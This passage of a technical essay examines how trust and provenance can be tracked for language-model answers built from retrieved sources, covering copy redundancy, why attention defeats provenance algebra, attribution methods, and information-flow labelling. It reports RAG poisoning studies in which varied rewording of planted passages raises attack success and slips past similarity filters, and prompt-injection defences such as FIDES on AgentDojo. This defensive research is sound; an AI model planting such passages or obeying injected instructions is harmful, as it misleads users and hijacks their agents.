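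Copies sometimes contain errors. Suppose an answer rests on the pump manual, which has trust value 0.8, but the assistant has only translations of it, each accurate with probability 0.9. If $m$ is the manual's token and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are tokens for two translations, the record is $mc_1 + mc_2$. One translation gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Two translations with independent errors give 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792, because the probability that at least one is accurate is 0.99. Adding more translations never raises the value above the manual's 0.8.

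If the magazine only reprinted the post, its token $n$ stands for the reprinting, and the record $nf$ can't score above the post's 0.3. If the magazine's staff also tested the pump, the test is a second root with its own token $t$, and the record becomes $nf + nt$, so the article can deserve more trust than the post.

### Why the text alone does not reveal ancestry

Web pages seldom state where they got their claims, so it is tempting to infer ancestry from the wording. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no method can do this reliably in general. Consider a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely at the outset. Two reports say yes, and each source is right with probability 0.7. If the second report is a copy of the first, the credence in "yes" should be 0.7. If the two are independent, it should be

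$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.845.$$

The reports are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only their content and the accuracy of the sources has to return the same number for both. The best compromise, about 0.772, is wrong by 0.072 in each case.

Bara therefore defines redundancy without referring to wording or authorship. Let $\Theta$ be the unknown truth, $R$ the reports already available and $Z$ a new one. The new report is redundant if

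$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0,$$

where $I$ measures how much $Z$ would reduce the uncertainty about $\Theta$ for someone who already has $R$. A second paraphrase of a post can satisfy this condition even if it shares hardly any words with the first, while two independent measurements in identical words can fail it.

A related result limits how much information copies can contain together. If every report in a collection $Y$ comes only from the evidence $E$, then $I(\Theta; Y) \le I(\Theta; E)$. A hundred summaries of the manual can't contain more information about the pump than the manual does. This assumes that whoever wrote the summaries added no information from elsewhere. A language model might correct a misprint using what it learned in training, in which case its training data is another root.

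### What another reading of the same document is worth

Between an exact copy and an independent source lies a second reading of the same document. Suppose a document gives an estimate whose random error has variance $\sigma^2$, and each of $m$ readers adds an independent error with variance $\nu^2$. The average of their readings then has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\nu^2}{m}.$$

More readers reduce the second term, but they can't reduce the first, which is the document's own error.

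Let $\rho = \sigma^2 / (\sigma^2 + \nu^2)$ be the share of a single reading's error variance that comes from the document. The $m$ readings are then worth

$$\frac{m}{1 + \rho(m-1)}$$

readings of separate documents. Each reading therefore counts at a discount of $1/[1 + \rho(m-1)]$. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, proposes the same discount as an approximation for groups of sources with a common origin, in systems that use language models to interpret evidence. Bara shows that it is exact when the errors follow a bell curve and every pair of readings is equally correlated.

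For example, a yes-or-no claim might start at even odds and have four supporting reports, each from a source with accuracy 0.7. One such report gives odds of 7 to 3. Four independent reports raise those odds to the fourth power, which gives a credence of about 0.97. If the reports share a root and $\rho = 0.5$, each counts as 1/2.5 = 0.4 of an independent report, so the four count as 1.6. Raising 7/3 to the power 1.6 gives odds of about 3.9 to 1, or a credence of 0.80. With this $\rho$, no number of reports can count for more than two independent ones, which would give a credence of 0.845. The discount is only an approximation for yes-or-no claims, and someone still has to estimate $\rho$.

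Wu also points out that votes leave out the sources that did not confirm the claim, an error that discounting doesn't fix. Suppose each source would confirm a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.2, and the initial credence is 0.2. If two out of three independent sources confirm the claim, the credence should be about 0.39. If two out of six do, it should be about 0.001. The claim gets two votes in both cases. A source's failure to confirm the claim should count against it only if the source would have been expected to confirm it if it were true, so a page about the pump's paint shouldn't count.

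### Bara's experiments

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue for a quarter. Each memo gave one part of the revenue directly, another as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over an earlier figure. The total in each memo differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount, so an estimate could be wrong even if the model read the memo perfectly.

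In the first experiment, the model read the same memo up to 32 times for each of 300 companies. Bara combined the readings and calculated a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. When the calculation treated the readings as independent, the range contained the true revenue for 94.0% of companies with one reading, but for only 26.3% with 32. More readings narrowed the range but did not reduce the memo's own error. When the calculation allowed for the shared memo, the range contained the true revenue for between 85.0% and 94.0% of companies.

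The second experiment kept the number of readings at 16 and varied the number of memos. With one memo, the ranges contained the true revenue 40.0% of the time when the readings were assumed to be independent and 86.0% of the time when the method corrected for the shared memo. With 16 separate memos, both methods reached 92.7%. The overconfidence therefore came from treating readings of the same memo as independent, not from the number of readings.

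Even the corrected ranges were somewhat too narrow, because the model tended to make the same mistake each time it read a memo. Averaging 32 readings reduced the error variance from about 9,200 to 7,500. If the reading errors had been independent, it should have fallen from about 7,600 to 2,700. On a separate set of 100 companies, Bara estimated the correlation between these errors at 0.72. Including this correlation raises the effective $\rho$ from 0.33 to 0.81, so 32 readings are worth about 1.2 independent ones instead of 2.8.

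With this further correction, the ranges contained the true revenue between 94.0% and 95.3% of the time. Bara decided to test the correction only after seeing the simpler model fail, but estimated its parameters on separate data. The size of the correlation may be specific to this small model and its arithmetic, since Bara tested no other model or kind of task. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat several agents built on the same model as independent readers.

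A complete record of roots would not account for every dependence either. Two laboratories may test different pumps with gauges that have the same fault. Publishers also have a reason to hide their sources when appearing independent gives their reports more weight, and an attacker can invent several "original" tests. Deciding which roots are genuine again raises Douceur's problem of identity.

### Filters based on similarity

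When there is no record of where documents came from, their similarity may still help show whether they share a source. Bara tested a method that groups reports whose explanations have similar embeddings and treats each group as one source. For each of 200 companies, four reports came either from one memo or from four memos. Bara then replaced the explanations with prepared texts in similar or different wording, without changing the estimates.

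Changing the wording altered the average number of groups by 1.425. Changing the number of memos from one to four altered it by only 0.040, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At every similarity cut-off, the method either wrongly merged at least 84.6% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos or wrongly split at least 84.6% of the differently worded pairs from the same memo. The texts were prepared to make this a severe test, and ordinary reports would probably contain more clues to their origin.

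An attacker can create the same difficulty on purpose. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) gave a language model ten passages for each of 500 questions. Six were planted to support the same wrong answer, two supported the right answer, and two were others. The planted passages were nearly identical in one version of the test and varied in wording in the other.

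The model gave the planted answer to 4.0% of the questions when the passages were nearly identical and to 22.8% when the wording varied. But it also answered correctly less often with the near-identical passages (16.4% against 19.2%), and more often declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer. Lee and Kim made this comparison with one model, now dated, and a fixed mix of passages, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other systems.

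They also measured how well similarity filters detect the two kinds of planted set. One filter compares shared words, and the other compares embeddings:

| Filter and cut-off | Near-identical sets detected | Varied sets detected | Genuine pairs on the same topic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words, 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Embeddings, 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embeddings, 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
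| Embeddings, 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The last column gives false positives as a share of pairs. Ten genuine passages on the same topic form 45 pairs, so the filter with a cut-off of 0.90 would wrongly flag about five of those pairs on average. A cut-off of 0.95 would reduce that to about one, but the filter would miss one varied set in seven. Some of the flagged passages may be independent corroboration that the operator wants to keep.

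### Detecting coordinated passages

The 2027 conference paper *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu) describes CoordGuard, a method from October 2026 that looks for groups of passages close both to each other and to the question. For each pair of retrieved passages, CoordGuard multiplies their similarity to each other by the lower of their two similarities to the question. It then links the pairs that score unusually high for that question, and scores each linked group on how similar its passages are, how relevant they are and how many there are. In its strictest mode, CoordGuard removes the highest-scoring group whenever it finds one.

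Li and colleagues planted three passages per question and gave the language model the five highest-ranked passages. At least one planted passage reached the top five for 94.1% of the questions, and all three did for 52.9%. A tiny number of documents in the index can therefore make up most of what the model reads.

This matters for defences that rely on agreement between passages. Two such defences were tested in a simplified form in which they behaved identically. Against them, the attack succeeded 22.8% of the time when one planted passage had reached the model, 51.9% with two, and 59.1% with three. With no defence, the overall rate was 57.6%.

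The strict mode of CoordGuard lowered the overall attack success rate to 16.7%, but it also lowered accuracy on questions without planted passages from 32.8% to 19.2%. It removed passages from about 90% of those questions, because genuine documents about the same fact also form close groups. In 80% of the cases where it reduced accuracy, the only passages supporting the right answer were in the group it removed. A milder mode, which intervenes only when a group's score is high compared with scores for ordinary questions, kept accuracy at 31.5%, but the attack succeeded 33.1% of the time.

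Preventing the planted answer did not usually produce the right one. On questions where the attack had succeeded without a defence, the strict mode led to the correct answer 21.0% of the time and to a different wrong answer 60.8% of the time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method's geometry can be used to check for coordination but not for truth.

A system that only calculates trust values can map all the passages in a suspicious group to one root instead of deleting them. This keeps whatever evidence they contain, but loses some credit for corroboration if they turn out to be independent. The operator can also evaluate the polynomial under both assumptions. For the pump answer with four similar posts, the probability is 0.804 if the posts share a root and 0.933 if they are independent. The answer passes a cut-off of 0.8 either way, but with a cut-off of 0.9 someone has to find out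 where the posts came from.

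## Why a language model's attention does not obey the algebra

The record $rm + f$ describes a database query, in which every step is a sum or a product. A language model combines the register, the manual and the forum post differently. Most current models are transformers, which represent each word or part of a word as a vector and revise these vectors over many layers. Within a layer, only an operation called attention moves information between positions in the text, so this is where documents mix.

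### The formula

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, write attention as

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = AV, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

The layer uses each position's current vector to compute a query, a key and a value, which are that position's rows in the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. Multiplying $Q$ by the transpose of $K$ gives a score for every query with every key, and $d$ is the number of entries in each query. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weights in $A$ determine how much of each value goes into each position's output.

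For a single position with query $q$, the formula becomes

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

A layer does several attention calculations in parallel, each called a head. It adds their results to the position's old vector and passes the sum through its own small neural network. The attention formula contains no trust value, and a document's weight depends on how well its keys match the query, regardless of who wrote it.

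### If the weights were fixed

With constant weights $a_j$, the output would be a sum of the sources' values, each multiplied by a fixed number. Provenance for such calculations already exists. Yan, Tannen and Ives (2016), in *Fine-grained Provenance for Linear Algebra Operators*, took the method that *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* uses to attach provenance tokens to numbers, and extended it to matrices. Write $p * M$ for a matrix $M$ annotated with the polynomial $p$. The main law, as Wu, Tannen and Davidson (2020), in *PrIU*, state it, is

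$$(p_1 * M_1)(p_2 * M_2) = (p_1 p_2) * (M_1 M_2).$$

Multiplying two matrices counts as joint use, so their annotations multiply too. Setting a provenance token to 0 turns the matrices it annotates into zero matrices, and setting it to 1 leaves them unchanged.

Wu and colleagues used this to remove examples from the training data of regression models without retraining. Suppose the trained model's parameters are $(x^2y * u) + (yz^4 * v)$, where $x$, $y$ and $z$ stand for training examples and $u$ and $v$ are vectors. If someone withdraws $z$, the parameters become $u$. On dense data, removing examples this way was up to a hundred times faster than retraining.

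Attention with fixed weights would be just as easy to handle. For the pump, the output would be

$$(r * a_r v_r) + (m * a_m v_m) + (f * a_f v_f),$$

and withdrawing the forum post would delete the last term.

### Every weight depends on every source

Suppose two passages state that the pump must not run at 10 bar, and a forum post states that it may. For simplicity, let each of the three occupy one position and have a single number as its value, 1 for the post and −1 for each of the others. If all three have the same attention score, each gets a third of the weight, and the output is $(1 - 1 - 1)/3 = -1/3$.

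If the post instead appears four times, the copies get four sixths of the weight, or two thirds, and the output changes sign, to $(4 - 2)/6 = 1/3$. In general, $k$ copies with score $s$ contribute $k e^s = e^{s + \ln k}$ to the denominator, so four copies have the same effect as one copy whose score is higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Attention therefore breaks the law $a + a = a$, which makes the maximum ignore copies.

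The weight on each of the other two passages fell from a third to a sixth, although nobody had changed either passage. In a positive query, adding a row does not change existing derivations, and the earlier integrity check relied on this.

The fixed-weight record also gives the wrong result when a source is withdrawn. With tokens $x$ and $y$ for the two passages, the record of the first output is $(f * \tfrac13) + (x * {-\tfrac13}) + (y * {-\tfrac13})$. Setting $f$ to 0 gives −2/3. But if the model reads only the two remaining passages, each gets half the weight, and the output is −1. Deleting a source after the calculation therefore gives a different result from deleting it before, which the homomorphism theorem rules out for positive queries.

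For a single attention step, we can repair this in the same way as for averages, by keeping the numerator and denominator apart:

$$\frac{(f * 1) + (x * {-1}) + (y * {-1})}{(f * 1) + (x * 1) + (y * 1)}.$$

Setting $f$ to 0 now gives −2/2 = −1, as it should. With unequal scores, each term also gets a factor of $e^{s_j}$.

The repair fails at the next layer. Averaging trust values allows the division to come last, but a transformer must divide immediately because it uses the quotient to compute new queries and keys, then takes exponentials of their products. Semirings have no division operation. Wu and colleagues write a fraction in one of their formulas, but only as notation, since its denominator becomes an ordinary whole number once every provenance token is set to 0 or 1. Setting every provenance token to 0 or 1 before a language model's first layer is also possible, but it amounts to rerunning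 the model on the remaining documents.

### Contributions that cancel

Values can be negative, so two sources can cancel each other. If a head gives equal weight to passages with values 1 and −1, its output is 0, and withdrawing the second passage raises it to 1. Ordinary arithmetic with negative numbers satisfies all the semiring laws, but it lacks a property shared by trust scales and provenance polynomials, in which a sum is 0 only if all its terms are. Without that property, an output of 0 does not mean that nothing contributed to it, and withdrawing a source can create an effect that was absent before.

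Cancellation also makes the weights hard to interpret. Suppose three passages have the values 0, 1 and 2. Equal weights give an output of 1, but so do weights of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, or 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. The middle passage might have 90% of the weight or 10%, and every later computation would be the same.

Brunner and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the text is long enough. If the text has $n$ positions and each value is a vector of length $d_v$, the weights can vary in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions without changing the head's output. In BERT, the older model they studied, $d_v$ is 64, so a text of 512 positions leaves at least 447 such directions. The model still computes one set of weights for each text, but part of it has no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues found that this part makes up a larger share of the weights as the text gets longer, and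 a context full of retrieved documents is much longer than anything they tested.

### Order, thresholds and mixed positions

Addition in a semiring is commutative, so $r + m$ and $m + r$ are the same record. But swapping the register and the manual changes a transformer's calculation. A transformer usually encodes each piece's position along with its content, and in models that generate text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. If the manual comes after the register, the manual's vectors can take in content from the register, but not the other way round.

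The small network after attention is nonlinear. One of its units might compute $\max(0, x - 1)$, which doesn't preserve addition as a homomorphism must. If two sources each contribute 0.6 to $x$, either one alone produces 0, but both together produce 0.2. Both sources are needed for a positive output, as in joint use, which is recorded as a product. If each contributed 1.5, either would be enough, as in alternative use, which is recorded as a sum. The right operation therefore depends on the size of the contributions, which depends on what else is in the context.

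Wu and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem, because logistic regression contains a curve. They replaced the curve with a million short straight segments so that the matrix laws applied again. But the choice of segment depends on the data present during training, so the approximation worsens as more data is withdrawn. Their error bound includes a term proportional to the square of the share withdrawn. That square is 0.000001 for one training example in a thousand and about 0.11 for one document in three. The bound covers only regression, but it suggests why a method that works for large training sets may not carry over to a context with a handful of documents.

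The factorisation theorem assumes that each input carries its own provenance token. But after one layer, a position in the middle of the forum post holds a mixture of the post and the text before it. Brunner and colleagues found strong mixing of this kind in BERT, where a word's contribution to its own position shrank with every layer but usually remained the largest.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, show that a document can affect a model's internal vectors at words outside the document. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small and now dated model, the same question with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. In one example, the question asked for Uganda's capital and the relevant document said it was Kampala. Swapping the vector at the word "Uganda" in the question between the two runs was enough to restore or remove the citation. The question's wording was the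 same in both runs, so that vector must have carried information about the document, and a provenance record that credited it entirely to the user would be wrong.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accordingly treats separating the sources inside a model (2026) as an open research challenge.

The union of the inputs' sources remains a valid record throughout, but it is coarse. *Fast Capture of Cell-Level Provenance in Numpy* (Zhao and Krishnan, 2025) tracks numerical arrays by recording this union for each output number. The record is informative for a filter that averages neighbouring pixels, since each result depends on only a few of them. In attention, $e^s$ is never 0, so every position the model can draw on gets some weight, and the union soon contains every document. For the pump, we can therefore compute only the lineage $\{r, m, f\}$ and the minimum trust across all sources.

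### Reading provenance from the weights

Researchers argued for several years about whether attention weights can indicate roughly which documents mattered, even if the weights don't obey the algebra. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reported that the weights correlate poorly with other measures of importance, and that large changes to them often have little effect on the output. Serrano and Smith found in the same year that the weights do predict the effect of setting them to zero, but that gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, predict it better. Others replied that the weights can still offer a plausible account of a model's behaviour.

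Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, attributed part of the problem to mixing, because weight on a position in later layers isn't weight on the word that started there. Attention rollout, one of two methods they proposed for tracing weights back to the original words, multiplies the weights along each path through the layers and adds the products. It first averages the attention weights with a matrix in which every position has weight 1 on itself, to account for the old vector that each position keeps.

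Suppose two positions each place half their attention on themselves and half on each other. After the averaging, each keeps 0.75 and takes 0.25 from the other. Over two layers, the share of a position's original content in its own vector is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. A provenance polynomial uses the same arithmetic, multiplying for joint use (here, along a path) and adding for alternative use (here, across paths). The other method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities. A path can carry only as much as its smallest weight, and because paths can share a pipe, a maximum-flow algorithm replaces the sum.

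Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, measured the change in the prediction, and correlated these changes with the attention scores:

| Layer | Raw weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Tracing the weights back helped considerably in this model. In a second model, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, none of the three methods had a correlation with gradients above 0.14. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that in models that generate text, both tracing methods favour the beginning of the input unless one corrects for it.

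Rollout applies semiring arithmetic to weights that the model computed with every source present. Deleting a source from the rollout therefore repeats the earlier error, giving −2/3 instead of −1. Rollout also leaves out the values and the nonlinear networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

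Recent methods no longer treat all attention heads alike. *AttnComp* (2025) reports that certain heads in the middle layers are good at picking out relevant passages, and that weight on the first position of the context rises as the context becomes less relevant. A large weight there can therefore be a sign that the context has little the model can use.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method that learns how much to rely on each attention head. AT2 runs the model 32 times on each of 2,000 training examples, each time with a random half of the context removed, and records how the probability of the model's original response changes. It then fits one coefficient per head so that the weighted attention on a piece of text predicts the effect of removing it. Training takes about 64,000 runs, but scoring a new response takes less than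 half the time of a single run. AT2 performed as well as methods that repeat the removals for every response. Plain averages of attention weights did not, and they were quite inaccurate for one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images, using up to 1,152 attention values for each pair of image region and output passage. The method learns only from cases the model answered correctly, although people probably need provenance most when the answer is wrong.

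AT2 is good evidence that attention contains usable information about influence. Its scores still can't replace a provenance polynomial, because it predicts the effect of removing several sources by adding up their separate scores. Suppose a model answers "yes" about the pump exactly when $rm + f$ has a derivation left. Over all eight combinations of present and absent sources, the best additive fit gives the post a score of 0.75 and the register and the manual 0.25 each. Now suppose the polynomial is $fr + fm$, so the answer needs the post and at least one of the other two sources. The best fit gives the same three scores, even though the answer survives without the post only in the first case.

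### Asking the model for its sources

A model can also name its sources itself. Van Dort and Heuss call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the model used the document to construct its answer. If a model recalls a drug interaction from its training data and then cites a document that happens to confirm it, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

Whether the Llama model cited a source depended on many attention heads and layers. Disrupting one head removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, while restoring any single head typically brought back only 10–30%. The model's internal vector at the answer was not among the decisive parts. Citation seemed to depend largely on whether the same name occurred in the question and the document. Amplifying the relevant parts by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the accuracy of the answers,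 which suggests the model produces answers and citations by partly separate processes. Van Dort and Heuss located these parts using short questions with a single template, and did not trace the connections between them.

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, tested whether the sentences a model cites are enough to reproduce its answer. They used 500 question-document pairs from each of five collections, covering scientific papers, Wikipedia, contracts and medicine. They asked a model which numbered sentences its answer came from, then asked the question again with only those sentences as context. The model gave the same answer 65% of the time for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash, all now well out of date. In the remaining cases, a reader who checked only the cited sentences would have been reading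 text that did not lead the model to the same answer.

### Subsets that reproduce the answer

Lin and colleagues turn this test into a definition. Let $L(T, Q)$ be the model's answer to question $Q$ from text $T$. A selection $P$ of sentences from $T$, kept in their original order, is a verifiable provenance if $L(P, Q)$ is equivalent to $L(T, Q)$. When the answers differ in wording, another model judges whether they mean the same thing. In a separate test, such models judged this correctly about 94% of the time. A verifiable provenance is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. It is strictly minimal if no smaller selection of its sentences reproduces the answer.

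Lin and colleagues' system, BLIP, looks for a minimal set of sentences that reproduces the model's answer, much like a minimal witness of a database query. It can't follow the model's calculation as a database follows a query, so it reconstructs the provenance afterwards by experiment. It divides the text into 20 blocks, ranks them by similarity to the question and answer, and looks for a small group of top-ranked blocks that reproduces the answer. Then it deletes sentences until it can't remove another without changing the answer. On three of the collections, the recommended version kept about 3–8% of the text and cost 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as asking the original question.

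In two collections of tables where the correct source rows were known, BLIP's selection always included those rows and matched them exactly for at least 96% of the questions. The rows GPT-4o cited matched exactly for 62–79%. In a small study, eight participants rated the usefulness of BLIP's selections 4.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for passages found by similarity search.

Lin and colleagues call a task strongly monotonic if adding sentences to a verifiable provenance always gives another verifiable provenance, as with witnesses in a positive query. A task is weakly monotonic if, starting from any verifiable provenance, one can add the remaining sentences one at a time, in some order, and keep the answer at every step.

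They tested both properties on three collections. For strong monotonicity, they started from one minimal provenance per question, added random sentences from the same document in 100 ways, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. For weak monotonicity, they searched for a suitable order and gave up after 500 attempts.

| Model | Larger selections that kept the answer | Questions with a suitable order |
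|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 88.0% | 96.7% |

The middle column is an average over sampled selections, although Lin and colleagues present it as the percentage of strongly monotonic tasks. GPT-4o's 94% could mean that 94% of the questions never failed, or that every question failed 6% of the time. The lowest figure for a single collection was 81%, for Gemini on questions that require facts from several passages.

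In weakly monotonic tasks, as Lin and colleagues define them, a minimal provenance isn't always strictly minimal, although they also state that it is. Take a text with sentences 1 to 4, and suppose that only {1}, {1, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and the full text reproduce the answer. The task is weakly monotonic, because adding sentences 4, 2 and 3 to {1} in that order preserves the answer at every step. But {1, 2, 3} is minimal, since removing any one of its sentences changes the answer, and not strictly minimal, since it contains the smaller provenance {1}. The proof assumes that the path from {1} to the full text passes through {1, 2, 3}, which it doesn't here. Their claim is true under strong monotonicity.

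Strong monotonicity would also restore much of the algebra. Suppose a model answered the pump question monotonically and its answer had only two minimal provenances, the register together with the manual, and the post alone. Then $rm + f$ would correctly predict whether the model still gives that answer after any withdrawal. An operator could recover the polynomial without knowing anything about attention. BLIP can search for several minimal provenances but doesn't guarantee finding all of them, and missing one could make the trust value too low.

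The calculation breaks many of the algebra's laws but still comes close to monotonic behaviour, probably in part because an answer is a choice among words. An irrelevant sentence changes every weight and every vector slightly, but the answer stays the same as long as the same words remain the most likely.

### Reproducing an answer without supporting it

A model asked for the average of the numbers from 1 to 5 answers 3. It would give the same answer for a text that contains only the number 3, so {3} is a minimal provenance. Lin and colleagues use this example to show the limits of their definition. The definition works best for positive queries and for totals that can only grow, and is less useful for averages, negation and conditions such as "mentioned at most three times".

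Coincidences cause a similar problem. If someone asks when a paper appeared, an entry in its bibliography for another paper from the same year may contain the answer without supporting it. An answer the model learned in training may not depend on the text at all. An operator that multiplied the trust values of such a selection would be rating sentences that have little to do with whether the answer is true.

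### Honest text and hostile text

In the monotonicity tests, the added sentences came from the document the question was about. This ordinary surrounding text seldom changed the answer once the model had the information it needed to answer. The finding is useful when trimming a context or deciding how much of a long document a person has to check.

An attacker chooses passages for their effect rather than drawing sentences at random from an honest document. A single passage that changes the answer violates the integrity condition. Suppose only one in a hundred candidate passages would change the answer. A test with random passages would then show the model to be 99% monotonic, but an attacker who can try 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding one that works. An attacker who knows what persuades language models will need fewer attempts. In Lee and Kim's experiment, changing only the wording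 of the planted claim made a large difference.

Lin and colleagues didn't test planted text. If a planted passage changed an answer, BLIP would search for the sentences that reproduce the wrong answer and would probably return the planted ones. An investigator would then know which document to examine, but only after the model had given the wrong answer.

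## Labelling an answer after the model has mixed its sources

A system often has to label an answer before anyone acts on it. It controls what the model reads, so it can base the label on those sources even though it can't follow the model's calculation. The most cautious choice is to label the answer by everything in the context. A less cautious one is to find a smaller set of sources that gives a comparable answer, generate the answer again from that set alone, and label the new answer by that set. The least cautious is to keep the original answer, estimate which sources influenced it, and label it by those.

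### The most restrictive label in the context

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system for AI agents that labels an answer based on everything in the model's context. FIDES is designed to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. For example, an email might tell the agent to forward the user's mailbox.

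Every piece of data in FIDES has a label from a lattice, which is a set of labels ordered by how restrictive they are. Any two labels in the lattice have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The simplest integrity lattice contains only "trusted" and "untrusted", and the join of the two is "untrusted". A confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read a text, and the join of two such labels is their intersection. If maintenance and safety staff may read one report, and maintenance and sales staff may read another, only maintenance staff may read a summary of both.

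The model's response gets the join of the labels of everything in the context $C$:

$$\ell(\text{answer}) = \bigsqcup_{c \in C} \ell(c).$$

The result of a tool call gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and the data the tool read. Before each call, software outside the model checks the labels against a policy. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if neither the choice of tool nor the arguments derive from untrusted data. Another lets the agent send information only to people who are permitted to read it.

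If the labels are trust values, this rule gives an answer the lowest trust value among all the sources, so the pump answer gets 0.3 however the model combined them.

### Labels that only become stricter

Suppose the technician asks about the pump, and the forum post enters the conversation. Ten minutes later, the technician asks the agent to book a service visit. The booking has nothing to do with the post, but the model reads the whole conversation each time it plans a step, so its next tool call is untrusted and the policy blocks it.

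Security researchers call this label creep. A label can only become stricter as a session continues. If one tool result in twenty is untrusted, the chance that a conversation is still trusted after fifty results is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. Nearly every long session ends up with the same label, so the label gives no information about any particular answer.

FIDES limits label creep by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents. If the task requires reading the text, the planning model can call a separate model that has no tools, and FIDES stores that model's output in another variable.

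For example, to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the planning model chooses the email tool and the recipient before it sees anything untrusted. The separate model writes the summary, and the tool inserts it into the message. A policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body. This protects the plan but not the content, because an email could still instruct the separate model to write an empty summary.

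When the plan depends on what the text says, FIDES can restrict the separate model to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list. A policy may let the planning model see such an answer because it can't carry injected instructions. This helps an agent that needs to know whether an email contains a meeting request. It doesn't help with the pump, where the whole answer is one bit and a false forum post can make that bit wrong.

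Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with attacks planted in the data. The model was GPT-4o, now well out of date. The basic planner in the table reads every tool result directly:

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
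| Basic, with policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The percentages are the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The attack counts leave out cases that the benchmark scored as successes but Costa and colleagues found on inspection to be harmless or misjudged.

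The policy stopped the attacks with either planner, and hiding text recovered some of the lost usefulness. With the policy on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner on average, and 16 points more with the stronger model o1. Some of the remaining failures are unavoidable under such a policy, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker would want it to do.

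The zero depends on correct labels, which were easy to get in the test. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but an operator has no such list of attacks. The formal guarantee covers only data that flows directly into tool calls. If an agent sends a harmless message only when a confidential file mentions a merger, anyone who sees the message learns something about the file. Blocking such indirect flows would rule out most useful tool calls.

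### Generating the answer again from fewer sources

Labelling an answer by everything in the context is too strict when the answer didn't need the untrusted sources. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, let the model answer from the whole context, then look for a less restrictive label whose permitted sources alone still make the same answer likely.

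Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the original answer and $C_L$ the documents whose labels are no more restrictive than $L$. The label $L$ passes if

$$U(y \mid x, C) - U(y \mid x, C_L) \le \lambda.$$

$U$ is the negative of the answer's perplexity. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the answer's words. A label therefore passes if removing the more restricted documents raises the perplexity by no more than $\lambda$. The system then runs the model again on $C_L$ alone, discards the old answer, and returns the new one with the label $L$.

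In the pump example, suppose the trust values serve as labels and the original answer has two words. With all three sources, the model gives each word a probability of 0.9, so the perplexity is 1/0.9, or 1.11. With only the register and the manual, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, and the perplexity is 1.18. With only the register, they are 0.3 and 0.9, and the perplexity is 1.92. If $\lambda = 0.2$, the register and the manual pass together, but the register alone does not. The system then regenerates the answer from $r$ and $m$, and the new answer gets a trust label of 0.8 instead of 0.3.

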